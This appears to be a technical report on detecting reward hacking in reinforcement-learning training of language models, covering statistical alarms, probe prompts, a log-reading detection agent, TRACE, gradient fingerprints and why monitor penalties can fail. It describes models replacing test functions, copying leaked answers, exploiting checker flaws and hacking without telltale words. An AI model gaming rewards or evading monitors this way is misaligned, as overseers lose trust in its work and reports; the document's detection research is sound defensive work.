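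CUSUM is a standard method, but applying it to counts from reinforcement learning rollouts is this report's proposal, and there seem to be no published tests of it for catching reward hacks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single language model response to find where the model starts making things up. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes similar methods for models already in use.

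*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the best published test of an alarm rule in GRPO training, though it uses a different approach. Wang rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe next, and some learned to seek out perfectly predictable situations and stopped completing their tasks. A warning rule based on how much the prediction reward varied within groups caught all three collapses in a held-out set, 13 to 73 steps early, and raised at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. The result is encouraging, but the sample is so small that a rule that catches only 37% of collapses would still catch all three about one time in 20.

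### When the baseline moves

All these calculations treat the baseline as known. If a developer estimates it from ten steps' worth of rollouts, its standard error is about a third of the standard deviation of a single step. If the estimate is too low by that much, a CUSUM with h = 5 would falsely signal a rise about ten times as often. Using a hundred steps' worth would reduce the standard error to a tenth of a standard deviation. A developer can instead widen the limits. In the textbook chapter's example, with a baseline of 100 observations, the limits must be about 15% wider to give a 90% chance of achieving the intended false-alarm rate.

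A baseline can also become outdated as the model improves. If responses double in length because the model is learning to explain its work, and the keyword appears at the same rate per word, the share of responses containing it will rise from 2% to nearly 4%. Comparing each step with rollouts from 50 steps earlier, instead of with the starting model, avoids some of these false alarms, but it hides hacks that spread slowly. At the pace of the three-part format, a feature at 2% would reach only about 2.4% in 50 steps, and later comparisons would include that increase in the baseline. A developer could run both comparisons and treat an alarm from the fixed baseline alone as a sign of gradual change, which may or may not be a hack.

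A change in the mix of prompts can also change the keyword's rate. Suppose the keyword appears in 1% of answers to mathematics problems and 5% of stories. A batch with three times as many mathematics problems as stories has a rate of 2%, and reversing the proportions raises it to 4%, even though the model has not changed. This increase would usually stay within a three-sigma limit, but a CUSUM, which is more sensitive, would raise a false alarm in about nine steps.

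Some training algorithms change the prompt mix automatically. *NGRPO* (2025) describes two variants of GRPO that drop prompts whose sampled answers are all correct. The remaining problems are harder, so the average response in training gets longer and the average reward falls. With one variant, DAPO, responses to a separate set of evaluation problems steadily got shorter during the same training.

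### Probe prompts

The remedy is a fixed set of *probe prompts*, which the developer gives to the model at regular intervals and never uses for training. Any change in the responses must then come from a change in the model or from chance. Generating 256 responses to these prompts every ten steps would increase the number of responses in the biography run by about 10%.

Fixed prompts also reduce the noise. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts, and those differences don't vary from one check to the next when the prompts are the same. The standard error becomes

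√((1 − ρ) · p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 256) = 0.78 percentage points,

and the three-sigma limit falls from 7.25% to 4.35%. Clustering, which made the ordinary limit higher, now makes it slightly lower than it would be with 256 independent responses. The developer needs a good baseline from the same prompts, which means sampling the starting model on them many times before training.

Probe prompts should resemble the training prompts. General questions would never reveal a hack that replaces a test function, because the model can use it only on a coding task. The probe prompts should also cover several system prompts, because a behavior can spread from one to others, as it did with the goblins. Charts of ordinary rollouts remain useful because they cover every step and many more prompts. If only those charts raise an alarm, the first thing to check is whether the prompt mix changed,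 and the second is whether the model is using a hack that the probe prompts don't trigger.

### Checking whether the feature is rewarded

An alarm shows that a feature has become more common, but not whether the reward caused the increase. To test this, the developer can make the same within-prompt comparison that OpenAI made for goblins, using GRPO's advantages as the scores. If 7% of responses contain the keyword, ten steps give about 180 examples. Advantages have a standard deviation of about 1, so the average for these responses has a standard error of roughly 0.075. If responses with the keyword averaged 0.3 higher in advantage than those without it, the difference would be easy to detect.

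A clear difference means training is currently making the feature more common, and editing the word out of some responses can then show whether the word itself raises the reward. If there is no difference, the rise may have come from a change in the prompts or from a pattern carried over from other responses. It is worth asking someone to read the responses and decide whether the change is bad only after this check.

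### An agent that reads the logs

The procedure so far depends on a list of features chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the features itself. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent reads a finished training log with each rollout's step number, prompt, rubric, response and overall score. It has no access to the separate scores that reveal the planted bias in CHERRL runs. It can open any part of the log, run ready-made checks for common shortcuts, write its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses.

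In the successful cases that the paper describes, the agent worked like a careful human auditor. For the "feel free" hack, it sampled responses from early, middle and late in training and noticed that later ones tended to close with that phrase. It then counted the phrase at several steps and looked more closely at the steps around the rise. It reported that the hack began at step 91, which matches the reference value. If no hypothesis survives these checks, the agent can finish without raising an alarm.

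The researchers compared the detection agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on several models. They also tested simpler, fixed monitors that read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps but did not compare the steps or write code. The table shows the best version of the detection agent, the most accurate coding agent and the better of two fixed monitors. The first two used the model Qwen3.5-plus.

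| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, favoured words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medical, favoured phrase | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Medical, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
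| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Total error | | 120 | 198 | 217 on three runs |

A second version of the detection agent had a total error of 167 steps, and the coding agents' total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. Most of the best version's error came from the three-part format, whose onset is uncertain. Its total error was 11 steps when measured only by how far its answers fell outside the reference ranges.

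The detection agent's advantage over the coding agent in total error depends on the favoured-words run, where the coding agent was 104 steps late and the detection agent 16. On the other five runs, the coding agent's total error was slightly smaller (94 steps against 104), though the detection agent was still ahead when error was measured against the ranges (11 against 21). A single bad run accounts for at least half of the total error of every coding agent in the comparison, so six runs aren't enough to rank them reliably.

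The fixed monitors missed three runs. A polite closing phrase looks normal in any one response, and only a comparison across steps shows that it has become universal. A version that was also given the scores missed the same three runs and had a larger error on the rest. The fixed monitors' results also varied more when the test was repeated. In four runs with repeated trials, their reported onsets had a typical standard deviation of more than 100 steps, compared with about 8 for the detection agent.

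Comparing steps only helps if the agent looks at enough of them. In a development run with an older model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps of the favoured-words run. It recognised the hack but reported that it began at step 631, the last checkpoint, instead of step 116.

The agent's explanations were less accurate than its timing. It labelled the "feel free" hack "length inflation", although its evidence included the phrase, and it described the tone hack as padding with commentary. A developer who acted on the first label might add a length penalty and leave the phrase in place. The check for whether a feature is rewarded would help by testing the phrase and the length separately.

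At about 1.7 million tokens and five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough to start whenever a chart raises an alarm, or every 50 steps as a precaution. But Wang and colleagues tested it only on completed logs, where it could work backwards from the fully developed hack. The tests don't show how soon it would recognise a hack during training, before obvious examples exist. They also don't show its false-alarm rate, because all six logs contained a hack. The two CHERRL runs in which no hack appeared would have been a natural first test of that rate.

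The runs were also fairly easy. Each contained one planted bias, all trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, and most of the shortcuts left visible phrases or structures in the text. The researchers had also already used at least one of the six biases in the failed development run. A real judge may have several biases at once, and the resulting changes in style could overlap, making it harder to tell when each began.

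## How accurate are simple features, and which hacks do they miss?

The tests of the log-reading agent couldn't measure how often a detector flags honest answers. That requires a mixture of honest and hacked answers that people have labelled. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) built such a set in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* and compared simple features with more elaborate detectors.

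They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising posts, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and writing long answers with citations. GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B judged the outputs. Half of the training conditions used reinforcement learning, and the other half used direct preference optimization, which learns from ranked pairs of answers. Three people then labelled 1,200 instances, 300 for each task, and found gaming in 17.1% of them (about 205). An instance counted as gaming if its high score came from formatting, padding or invalid reasoning.

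### Precision, recall and F1

Three standard measures describe how well a detector agrees with the labels:

precision = hacked answers flagged / all answers flagged

recall = hacked answers flagged / all hacked answers

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, but its precision equals the rate of gaming, here 17.1%, so its F1 is only 0.29.

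| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length alone | 52.1% | 54.8% | 0.534 |
| Format features (bullets and headers) | 55.8% | 57.2% | 0.565 |
| Tracking the correlation between judge and human scores | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 |
| Full system with the Evaluator Stress Test | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 |
| Full system plus a judge prompt hardened against gaming | 78.9% | 79.1% | 0.789 |

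The difference in recall between length features and format features could easily be sampling noise, because each figure is based on about 205 gamed answers and has a standard error of about three percentage points. The difference between either of them and the full system is much larger than this error.

Akter and colleagues give conflicting figures for how well length alone detects gamed answers. They report an AUROC of 0.534, meaning that a random gamed answer has a 53.4% chance of getting a higher detector score than a random honest one, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the precision and recall in the table imply that length flags 55% of gamed answers and only 10% of honest ones, which would normally mean an AUROC above 0.7.

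The abstract gives the full system a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, for an F1 of 0.763. These figures are identical to those for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best result among eight combinations of task and judge. The average across all eight must be lower than the best, so the lower figures in the table are probably the right ones for the whole set.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports similar accuracy in games and simulated robotics, with 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. Some of its detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a developer training a language model usually can't measure, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate output statistics are.

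### How the stress test works

The Evaluator Stress Test rewrites an answer and checks how the judge's score changes. It makes five copies with different formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullets or removing headers. It then makes five copies that keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract the key information. Let Δ_format be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted copies, and let Δ_content be the original score minus the average score of the copies with altered content. The test statistic is

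G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value above 0.6 counts as gaming.

Akter and colleagues describe two answers that received similar scores from the judge. The first was a concise summary, which the judge scored 8.1 out of 10 and people scored 7.9. Changing its format lowered the judge's score by 0.08 and changing its content lowered it by 0.15, so G = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.15) = 0.35. The second answer repeated itself under many headers and bullets. The judge gave it 8.2, but people gave it 5.1. Changing its format lowered the judge's score by 0.31, while changing its content raised it by 0.12.

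The test flags the second answer, but G is 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12) = 1.63, outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper describes. If changing the content had raised the score by 0.35 instead, the denominator would be negative and the test would miss an even clearer case of gaming. Setting negative changes to zero before dividing would fix this and give the repetitive answer a G of 1.

The rewritten copies must also mean the same thing as the original. An automatic check of similarity and logical entailment passed 94.2% of the format rewrites. Among rewrites that failed this check, the share of honest answers flagged rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

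In Akter and colleagues' tests, the full system raised its alarm a median of three checkpoints, out of ten, before the point where people preferred the trained model's answers less than half of the time. This lead time was between two and four checkpoints in the middle half of cases. The examples come from the part of the system that compares the judge's scores with human scores. With GPT-4 as judge, the correlation between the two fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the run, and the alarm came at checkpoint 4. With Llama-3-70B as judge, it came at checkpoint 3. However, the paper's protocol for live monitoring allows no alarms during the first five checkpoints, which it reserves for calibration. The lead time therefore probably describes what the detector could have found in finished runs, with human scores available, and it doesn't show that formatting counts alone would give the same warning.

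### What an alarm is worth when hacks are rare

A precision of 74.2% sounds as if three alarms in four are real, but this is only true when hacks are as common as they were in the test. Let p be the share of answers that are hacked, R the recall, and F the share of honest answers that the detector flags. Then

precision = p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·F).

If 17.1% of answers are hacks (p) and the detector has a recall (R) of 78.6% and a precision of 74.2%, its false positive rate (F) is 5.6%. The paper gives 5.1% in one place and 6.2% in another. The table applies the same detector to 10,000 answers at two rates of hacking.

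| | 17.1% hacked | 1% hacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacked answers | 1,710 | 100 |
| Hacked answers flagged | 1,344 | 79 |
| Honest answers flagged | 467 | 558 |
| Precision | 74.2% | 12.3% |

With the same detector, seven out of eight alarms are false when the hacking rate is 1%. The rate is likely to be 1% or lower early in a hack, when a warning would be most useful. Stricter checks on the rewritten copies reduce the false-positive rate F to 3.1% and recall to 71.3%, but about 81% of alarms are still false at a 1% hacking rate.

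This matters a great deal for deciding whether a particular answer is a hack, for example to remove it from the training data. It matters less for deciding whether something has changed in a run, because a developer can count the flags in each batch and treat the total as another output statistic. The expected share of answers flagged is

F + p · (R − F).

With a false-positive rate (F) of 5.6% and 256 independent rollouts, the three-sigma limit on the flagged share is about 10%. The flagged share reaches that limit when 6% of answers are hacked. With length alone (F = 10.4%, recall R = 54.8%), it reaches the corresponding limit when 13% are hacked. Pooling ten steps lowers these hacking rates to about 2% and 4%. Clustering by prompt would raise all four. Akter and colleagues use a similar rule, intervening when their system flags more than 10% of a batch.

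A feature with a poor F1 can still give a useful alarm if F stays constant. When the feature is response length, F often changes, because honest answers can get longer as a model improves. Averaging over more rollouts doesn't correct for this.

### Shortcuts behind ordinary reasoning

Some hacks produce answers that look the same as honest ones. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems that began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. One problem asks how many carrots a horse can earn on a chessboard if it gains carrots for landing on black squares and pays rent for every move. The prompt begins with the answer, "0." The trained model calculated a net gain of two carrots, added a few sentences of justification, and concluded that the maximum was zero.

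To label such responses, the researchers replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one. A response counts as a hack if the model gets the problem right when the hidden answer is correct but fails when it is wrong. This counterfactual test doesn't require judging how the reasoning reads.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) checks whether surface features separate the two groups. It uses the same mathematics task and multiple-choice logic questions, where a hack means choosing the right option with faulty reasoning.

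| Task and training step | Words, hacked | Words, honest | Sentences, hacked | Sentences, honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, step 5 | 441 | 431 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Logic, step 10 | 410 | 394 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, step 5 | 299 | 288 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 282 | 292 | 26.6 | 28.2 |

No length threshold would separate the hacked answers from the honest ones, because their word counts differ by only 2% to 4%, and in mathematics which group is longer changes between the two steps. The 11-word gap at step 5 comes from 109 hacked and 261 honest answers, so it is about one standard error if word counts have a standard deviation of 100.

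Those figures cover only length, so they don't show whether the wording differs. The researchers also grouped answers by text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording. This gave an F1 of 0.58 on mathematics at both steps, while their own method, GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint), scored 0.77 and 0.76.

GRIFT computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. It does this for five layers and compresses the result into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups, and a language model reads 16 typical examples from each to decide which group contains the hacks. On the logic questions, GRIFT's F1 was around 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning.

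The method is slow. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average running time of 2.8 minutes per response, so checking all 256 rollouts from one step would take about 12 hours on similar hardware. The method also becomes inaccurate once most responses are hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. By step 20 of the mathematics run, more than 90% of responses were hacks and F1 had fallen to 0.16. A developer would therefore have to use the method on samples from early in a run.

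### Measuring when the reward is secured

Wang, Joshi and colleagues proposed another way to find hidden shortcuts, called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). A model that copies a hint knows its answer before it has reasoned at all, however long its explanation is. TRACE makes use of this as follows:

1. Take a finished response and cut its reasoning at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
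2. Make the model answer immediately from each cut, several times.
3. Calculate the average reward at each point.
4. Plot average reward against the share of reasoning used, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose an honest model earns average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning is about 0.33. A model that copies the hint might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98. The threshold is the model's average area before training, and anything higher counts as a hack.

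Wang, Joshi and colleagues also compared whole runs. The TRACE score rose sharply when a model began to use the hint and stayed flat in a run without the loophole. Reasoning length and the model's drift from its starting point changed similarly in both runs. This is stronger evidence against using length to detect hacking than the comparison of individual answers, because even the average length over many rollouts would not have distinguished the two runs.

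In one test with mathematics hints, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model reading the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In the coding version, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter model reading the reasoning stayed below 0.1. TRACE needs a task that requires reasoning, because an honest response also gets a high TRACE score if the model can answer at once. The score can also rise because a model has learned to keep writing after it has found the answer, so the researchers suggest measuring this effect on problems without loopholes.

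The same experiments include hacks that simple counts would probably have caught. In one, the checker accepted any negative number as correct, and models learned to solve the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. The language model that read the reasoning did especially badly on this hack because the reasoning was intact, but the share of final answers beginning with a minus sign would have risen far above its baseline. In another, the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". One small model left out its reasoning altogether, which made both TRACE and the language model unusable but would have shown up in the average length.

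In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a direct hint such as "12" with a calculation such as "3 × 3 + 3". The model then had to work out the hint in its reasoning, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor was much better at catching the shortcut. Shortcuts are likely to leave a trace in the text when they require reasoning, but may leave none when the model only has to copy an answer.

### Early exploits without telltale words

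An obvious way to look for hacks in code is to count words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in the model's reasoning. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested how often these words accompany real exploits. The group trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on coding problems whose checkers had deliberate flaws, and each prompt contained enough information to use the flaw. The researchers searched for these words in the reasoning behind successful exploits at several points in training.

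| Checkpoint | Share of attempts that were exploits | Exploits searched | Exploits with no telltale word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

The figure for checkpoint 6 represents three exploits out of four, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. The fall from 62.5% to 16.7% rests on far more cases and is clear. When a telltale word did appear, it also came earlier in the reasoning, at a median of 41% of the way through at checkpoint 44, compared with 74% at checkpoint 15. EleutherAI interprets the early exploits as accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that used the flaw, and thinks the model only later set out to exploit it.

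Combining the columns gives the share of all attempts that were exploits containing a telltale word. This share was about 0.17% at checkpoint 15, or less than one attempt in every two batches of 256, and 5.5% by checkpoint 44, or 14 per batch. A word count would therefore have missed the accidental phase but could have raised an alarm well before the end of training, when 61% of attempts were exploits. This assumes that the words were rare in honest reasoning, which isn't certain because the prompts described the flaws.

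These results come from supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, not from reinforcement learning. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning partly because it allowed more experiments and gave a smoother learning curve, and its *Investigating reward hacking* describes unexpected difficulty in getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards exploits from the first step, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce exploits that the model has already produced. Those exploits would probably be accidental at first, so the early gap in a word count might well be longer with reinforcement learning, but nobody has measured it in this setup.

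Searching the code would avoid the problem, because even an accidental exploit leaves a trace there. But this search requires knowing the flaw in advance, while a word such as "bypass" can point to a flaw that nobody knew about.

### Failures of substance

A program can count what a stylistic hack adds to the text, but other hacks earn credit for something that is missing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined these other hacks in models trained on medical and science questions, with an LLM judge checking each answer against a rubric. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

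With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement.

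The researchers sorted by cause all 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion. A criterion might require an answer to name a drug and explain why it is unsafe in pregnancy, and the judge gives full credit to an answer that only names the drug. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as a conclusion the judge could infer from context. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right general topic but not the specific point. These proportions barely changed as errors increased over training, so there was no new pattern to notice.

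A keyword search can't detect that an explanation is missing. Over training, answers got much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. A length alarm would probably have gone off, but the extra length would have looked like a result of answers becoming more complete, which was also happening. The only way to tell which credits the answers had earned is to compare each criterion with the text.

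The same paper offers a check that needs no outside judge, though it uses the model's probabilities and so is not an output statistic. The researchers sampled answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared how likely the model was to write them with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Across four runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the stronger judges' scores. It peaked within 100 steps of when they did, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Each setting had only one run, so the result needs repeating.

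Akter and colleagues found a similar blind spot in a stress test with 150 examples each of three kinds of gaming that don't depend on format.

| Kind of gaming | Caught by the stress test alone | Caught by tracking judge-human correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent on format | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

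Since the full system flags 5% or 6% of honest answers, a recall of 12% to 18% is only slightly better than no detection. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores works much better, but it requires new human scores throughout training. Invented citations are easier to catch than most failures of substance, because a program can extract each citation and look it up. The number of citations alone would be misleading, since it rises whether they are real or invented.

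### Hacks that are too rare or too diluted

A statistic can't detect a behaviour that hasn't appeared in the sample. In EleutherAI's experiment, four types of exploit never occurred at checkpoints 1, 6 or 15, even with 64 attempts at each of 62 problems, or nearly 4,000 per checkpoint. Zero cases in 4,000 independent attempts means the true rate is probably below 0.08%. The rate was 0.1% at checkpoint 25 and 44% by the last checkpoint. Most of these exploits were more complicated than the ones that appeared early, so the absence of complex hacks in an early sample is weak evidence that they won't appear later in training.

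EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of unseen exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards one, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Up to checkpoint 25, the estimates of the combined exploit rate were too low by factors of about 300 to 100,000. The trend in the estimates was more useful, and by about checkpoint 14 it ranked all six cases in which exploits later became common above all ten in which they didn't. However, eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made the task much easier than predicting the outcome of a single run.

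Other hacks are common enough to sample but affect only part of the data. Wang, Joshi and colleagues put hints into about 25% of their mathematics problems, all from one source, and the model learned to use them. Suppose a loophole exists only in prompts from one source, which make up 5% of the total, and shortens the answers to them by 30%. The overall mean length then falls by 1.5%. If the standard deviation of length is half the mean, the mean over ten steps of 256 independent rollouts has a standard error of 1%, so the drop is only 1.5 standard errors. For the 128 rollouts from the affected source, the standard error is 4.4%, so the 30% drop is almost seven standard errors.

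Splitting every statistic by data source and system prompt is one of the easiest improvements to make. OpenAI found the goblin mentions in its models' outputs this way, by splitting the count by personality. Splitting also produces more false alarms, because ten sources turn 200 features into 2,000. An average can also hide two changes that cancel out, such as shorter answers where a loophole exists and longer ones everywhere else. Tracking the spread of lengths as well as the mean would help detect such changes.

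### Is simple anomaly detection obsolete?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, argues that simple anomaly detection is now insufficient. This seems right for methods that rely only on counts. Output length changed in the same way in hacking and honest runs, most early exploits contained no telltale words, and the cases where rubric training gave credit wrongly had no wording in common.

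But several hacks in large models were visible in counts, including OpenAI's goblins and the self-praise in science answers. The log-reading agent also used a count to date the "feel free" hack, which the fixed monitors had missed. Language models that read responses also do very poorly on some hacks, with an F1 below 0.1 on hidden coding hints. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* reports that models detect hacks in code better when they look for the anomaly among several attempts than when they classify one attempt alone. This suggests that comparing outputs is still useful where counting words isn't enough.

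The likely hacks depend on where the reward comes from. Reward models and LLM judges respond to wording, so counts have a good chance of catching hacks against them. Hacks against automatic checks often depend on how the answer relates to something outside the response, such as a leaked solution in the prompt. If an honest model could have written exactly the same response, no statistic computed from the response alone can show that it was a hack.

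In those cases, changing the prompt makes more sense than counting more features. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with leaked answers and took no countermeasures. The model then got 67.9% of test problems right when the hint was correct, but only 5.7% counted as truly solved, meaning that the model was still right when the hint was wrong. Researchers can run this comparison on a few hundred problems without a detector, but they must first suspect that the number at the start of the prompt might matter.

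## What happens when a watched feature starts to affect the reward?

Counting how often a phrase appears in a model's responses has no effect on what the model learns. But once developers find a phrase that accompanies a hack, they may want to subtract reward from every response that contains it. The phrase will almost certainly become less common, but the hack may continue without it, and the developers will then have lost the evidence that led them to the hack.

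This is a case of Goodhart's law. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

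A feature of a model's outputs is a useful sign of a hack if most hacks contain it and few honest answers do. Developers measure both rates while the feature has no effect on the reward. After they penalise the feature, a hack without it can score higher than a hack with it. If the model can hack without producing the feature, training then lowers the share of hacks that contain it, and the feature stops being a useful sign.

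### A hack with two versions

Suppose a hack gets b more reward than an honest answer, and developers subtract c from the reward for any response with a certain visible feature. The model occasionally produces a version of the hack without the feature. That version may work less well, so let d be the reward it loses by leaving the feature out. For simplicity, assume honest answers never contain the feature.

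Compared with an honest answer, the hack now earns b − c with the feature and b − d without it. Under the reweighting formula, the odds of each version against an honest answer change at those rates:

odds with the feature = starting odds · exp((b − c) · η)

odds without the feature = starting odds · exp((b − d) · η)

The penalty removes the hack only if c and d are both larger than b. If d is smaller than both b and c, the version of the hack without the feature takes over, and the penalty removes only the signal. If c is smaller than both b and d, the hack keeps spreading with the feature, but more slowly.

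In this example, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 0. At the start, 2% of responses contain both the hack and the feature, and 0.02% contain the hack without the feature.

| Amount of training (η) | Hacks, no penalty | Hacks, with penalty | Responses with the feature, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 53% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| 6 | 89% | 7.6% | 0.005% |
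| 8 | 98% | 38% | Under 0.001% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% | Under 0.001% |

With the penalty, hacking first falls by about four-fifths, then rises again while the feature continues to disappear. The penalty delays the point where half of all responses are hacks from 3.9 to 8.5 units of training. A larger penalty would barely change this, because the penalty's size, c, doesn't appear in b − d.

The delay would probably be longer in practice, because with 256 rollouts per step, a version that starts at 0.02% of rollouts would appear only about once every 20 steps. If it never appeared, the penalty would stay effective until the end of the run.

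*Embedded Agency* uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where optimisation moves a system out of the range where a correlation held. In the example, 99% of hacks contained the feature when the developers measured it, and almost none did by the end.

### Features that belong to the hack

The size of d depends on what the feature does. One checker described earlier accepted any negative number as correct, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their answers. That hack requires the minus sign, so a large enough penalty on minus signs would end it, but the penalty would also punish correct answers that are negative.

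Other features only accompany a hack. When Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday", "iron" became 20 percentage points more common, but a story can easily mention Tuesday without mentioning iron. A penalty on "iron" would leave the bonus for "Tuesday" in place. Similarly, a model can exploit a coding task without using words like "bypass" in its reasoning. At one early checkpoint in EleutherAI's experiment, 62.5% of exploits came with no such word.

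The editing test described earlier estimates d, the average drop in reward (excluding the penalty) when hacked responses lose the feature. But the test covers only the edit that the developer thought of. If a judge rewards polite closings in general, deleting "feel free" might remove the whole bonus, and adding a different pleasantry would restore it. The penalty therefore has to cover everything that earns the bonus, which may be much broader than the phrase that first set off the alarm.

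### Monitors as penalties in a coding environment

Wong and colleagues tested penalties on Qwen3-4B in their coding environment, where the model could replace the function that ran its tests. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. They ran each condition with ten random seeds, for 400 steps per run. They counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if correct solutions fell below half their rate before training. By this definition, all ten runs without a monitor were hacked.

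One kind of monitor was an activation probe trained on deceptive responses from unrelated datasets. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, which was given the response and a general description of reward hacking but no description of the loophole. A flagged response lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned.

In most runs with either monitor, the model still hacked the reward. The models trained with the judge ended up slightly better at the coding problems than before training, and those trained with the probe slightly worse. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole. These results extend a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalties from a monitor of the model's chain of thought can fail to stop hacking while making the reasoning less revealing.

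The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving performance.

Part of the explanation is how much each strategy earns. When hacking usually broke out, the model was solving about 35% of the problems. With a 90% accurate monitor, the expected rewards were

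hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying the task: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The paper describes the false alarms as penalties on correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 assumes that 10% of all attempts are penalized. If only correct attempts could be penalized, trying the task would earn about 1.45. In both cases, trying the task earns more reward than hacking.

More generally, suppose a monitor has the same accuracy a on hacks and honest attempts, and the model solves a share s of the problems. Trying then pays more than hacking if

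a > 1 − s/2.

The monitor needs an accuracy above 82.5% at a solve rate of 35%, and above 90% at a solve rate of 20%, which is roughly where the model started. The required accuracy is lower for easier problems, which is one reason to expect less hacking on them.

### Random errors and patterned errors

The same calculation works for the real monitors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

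| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| LLM judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Activation probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

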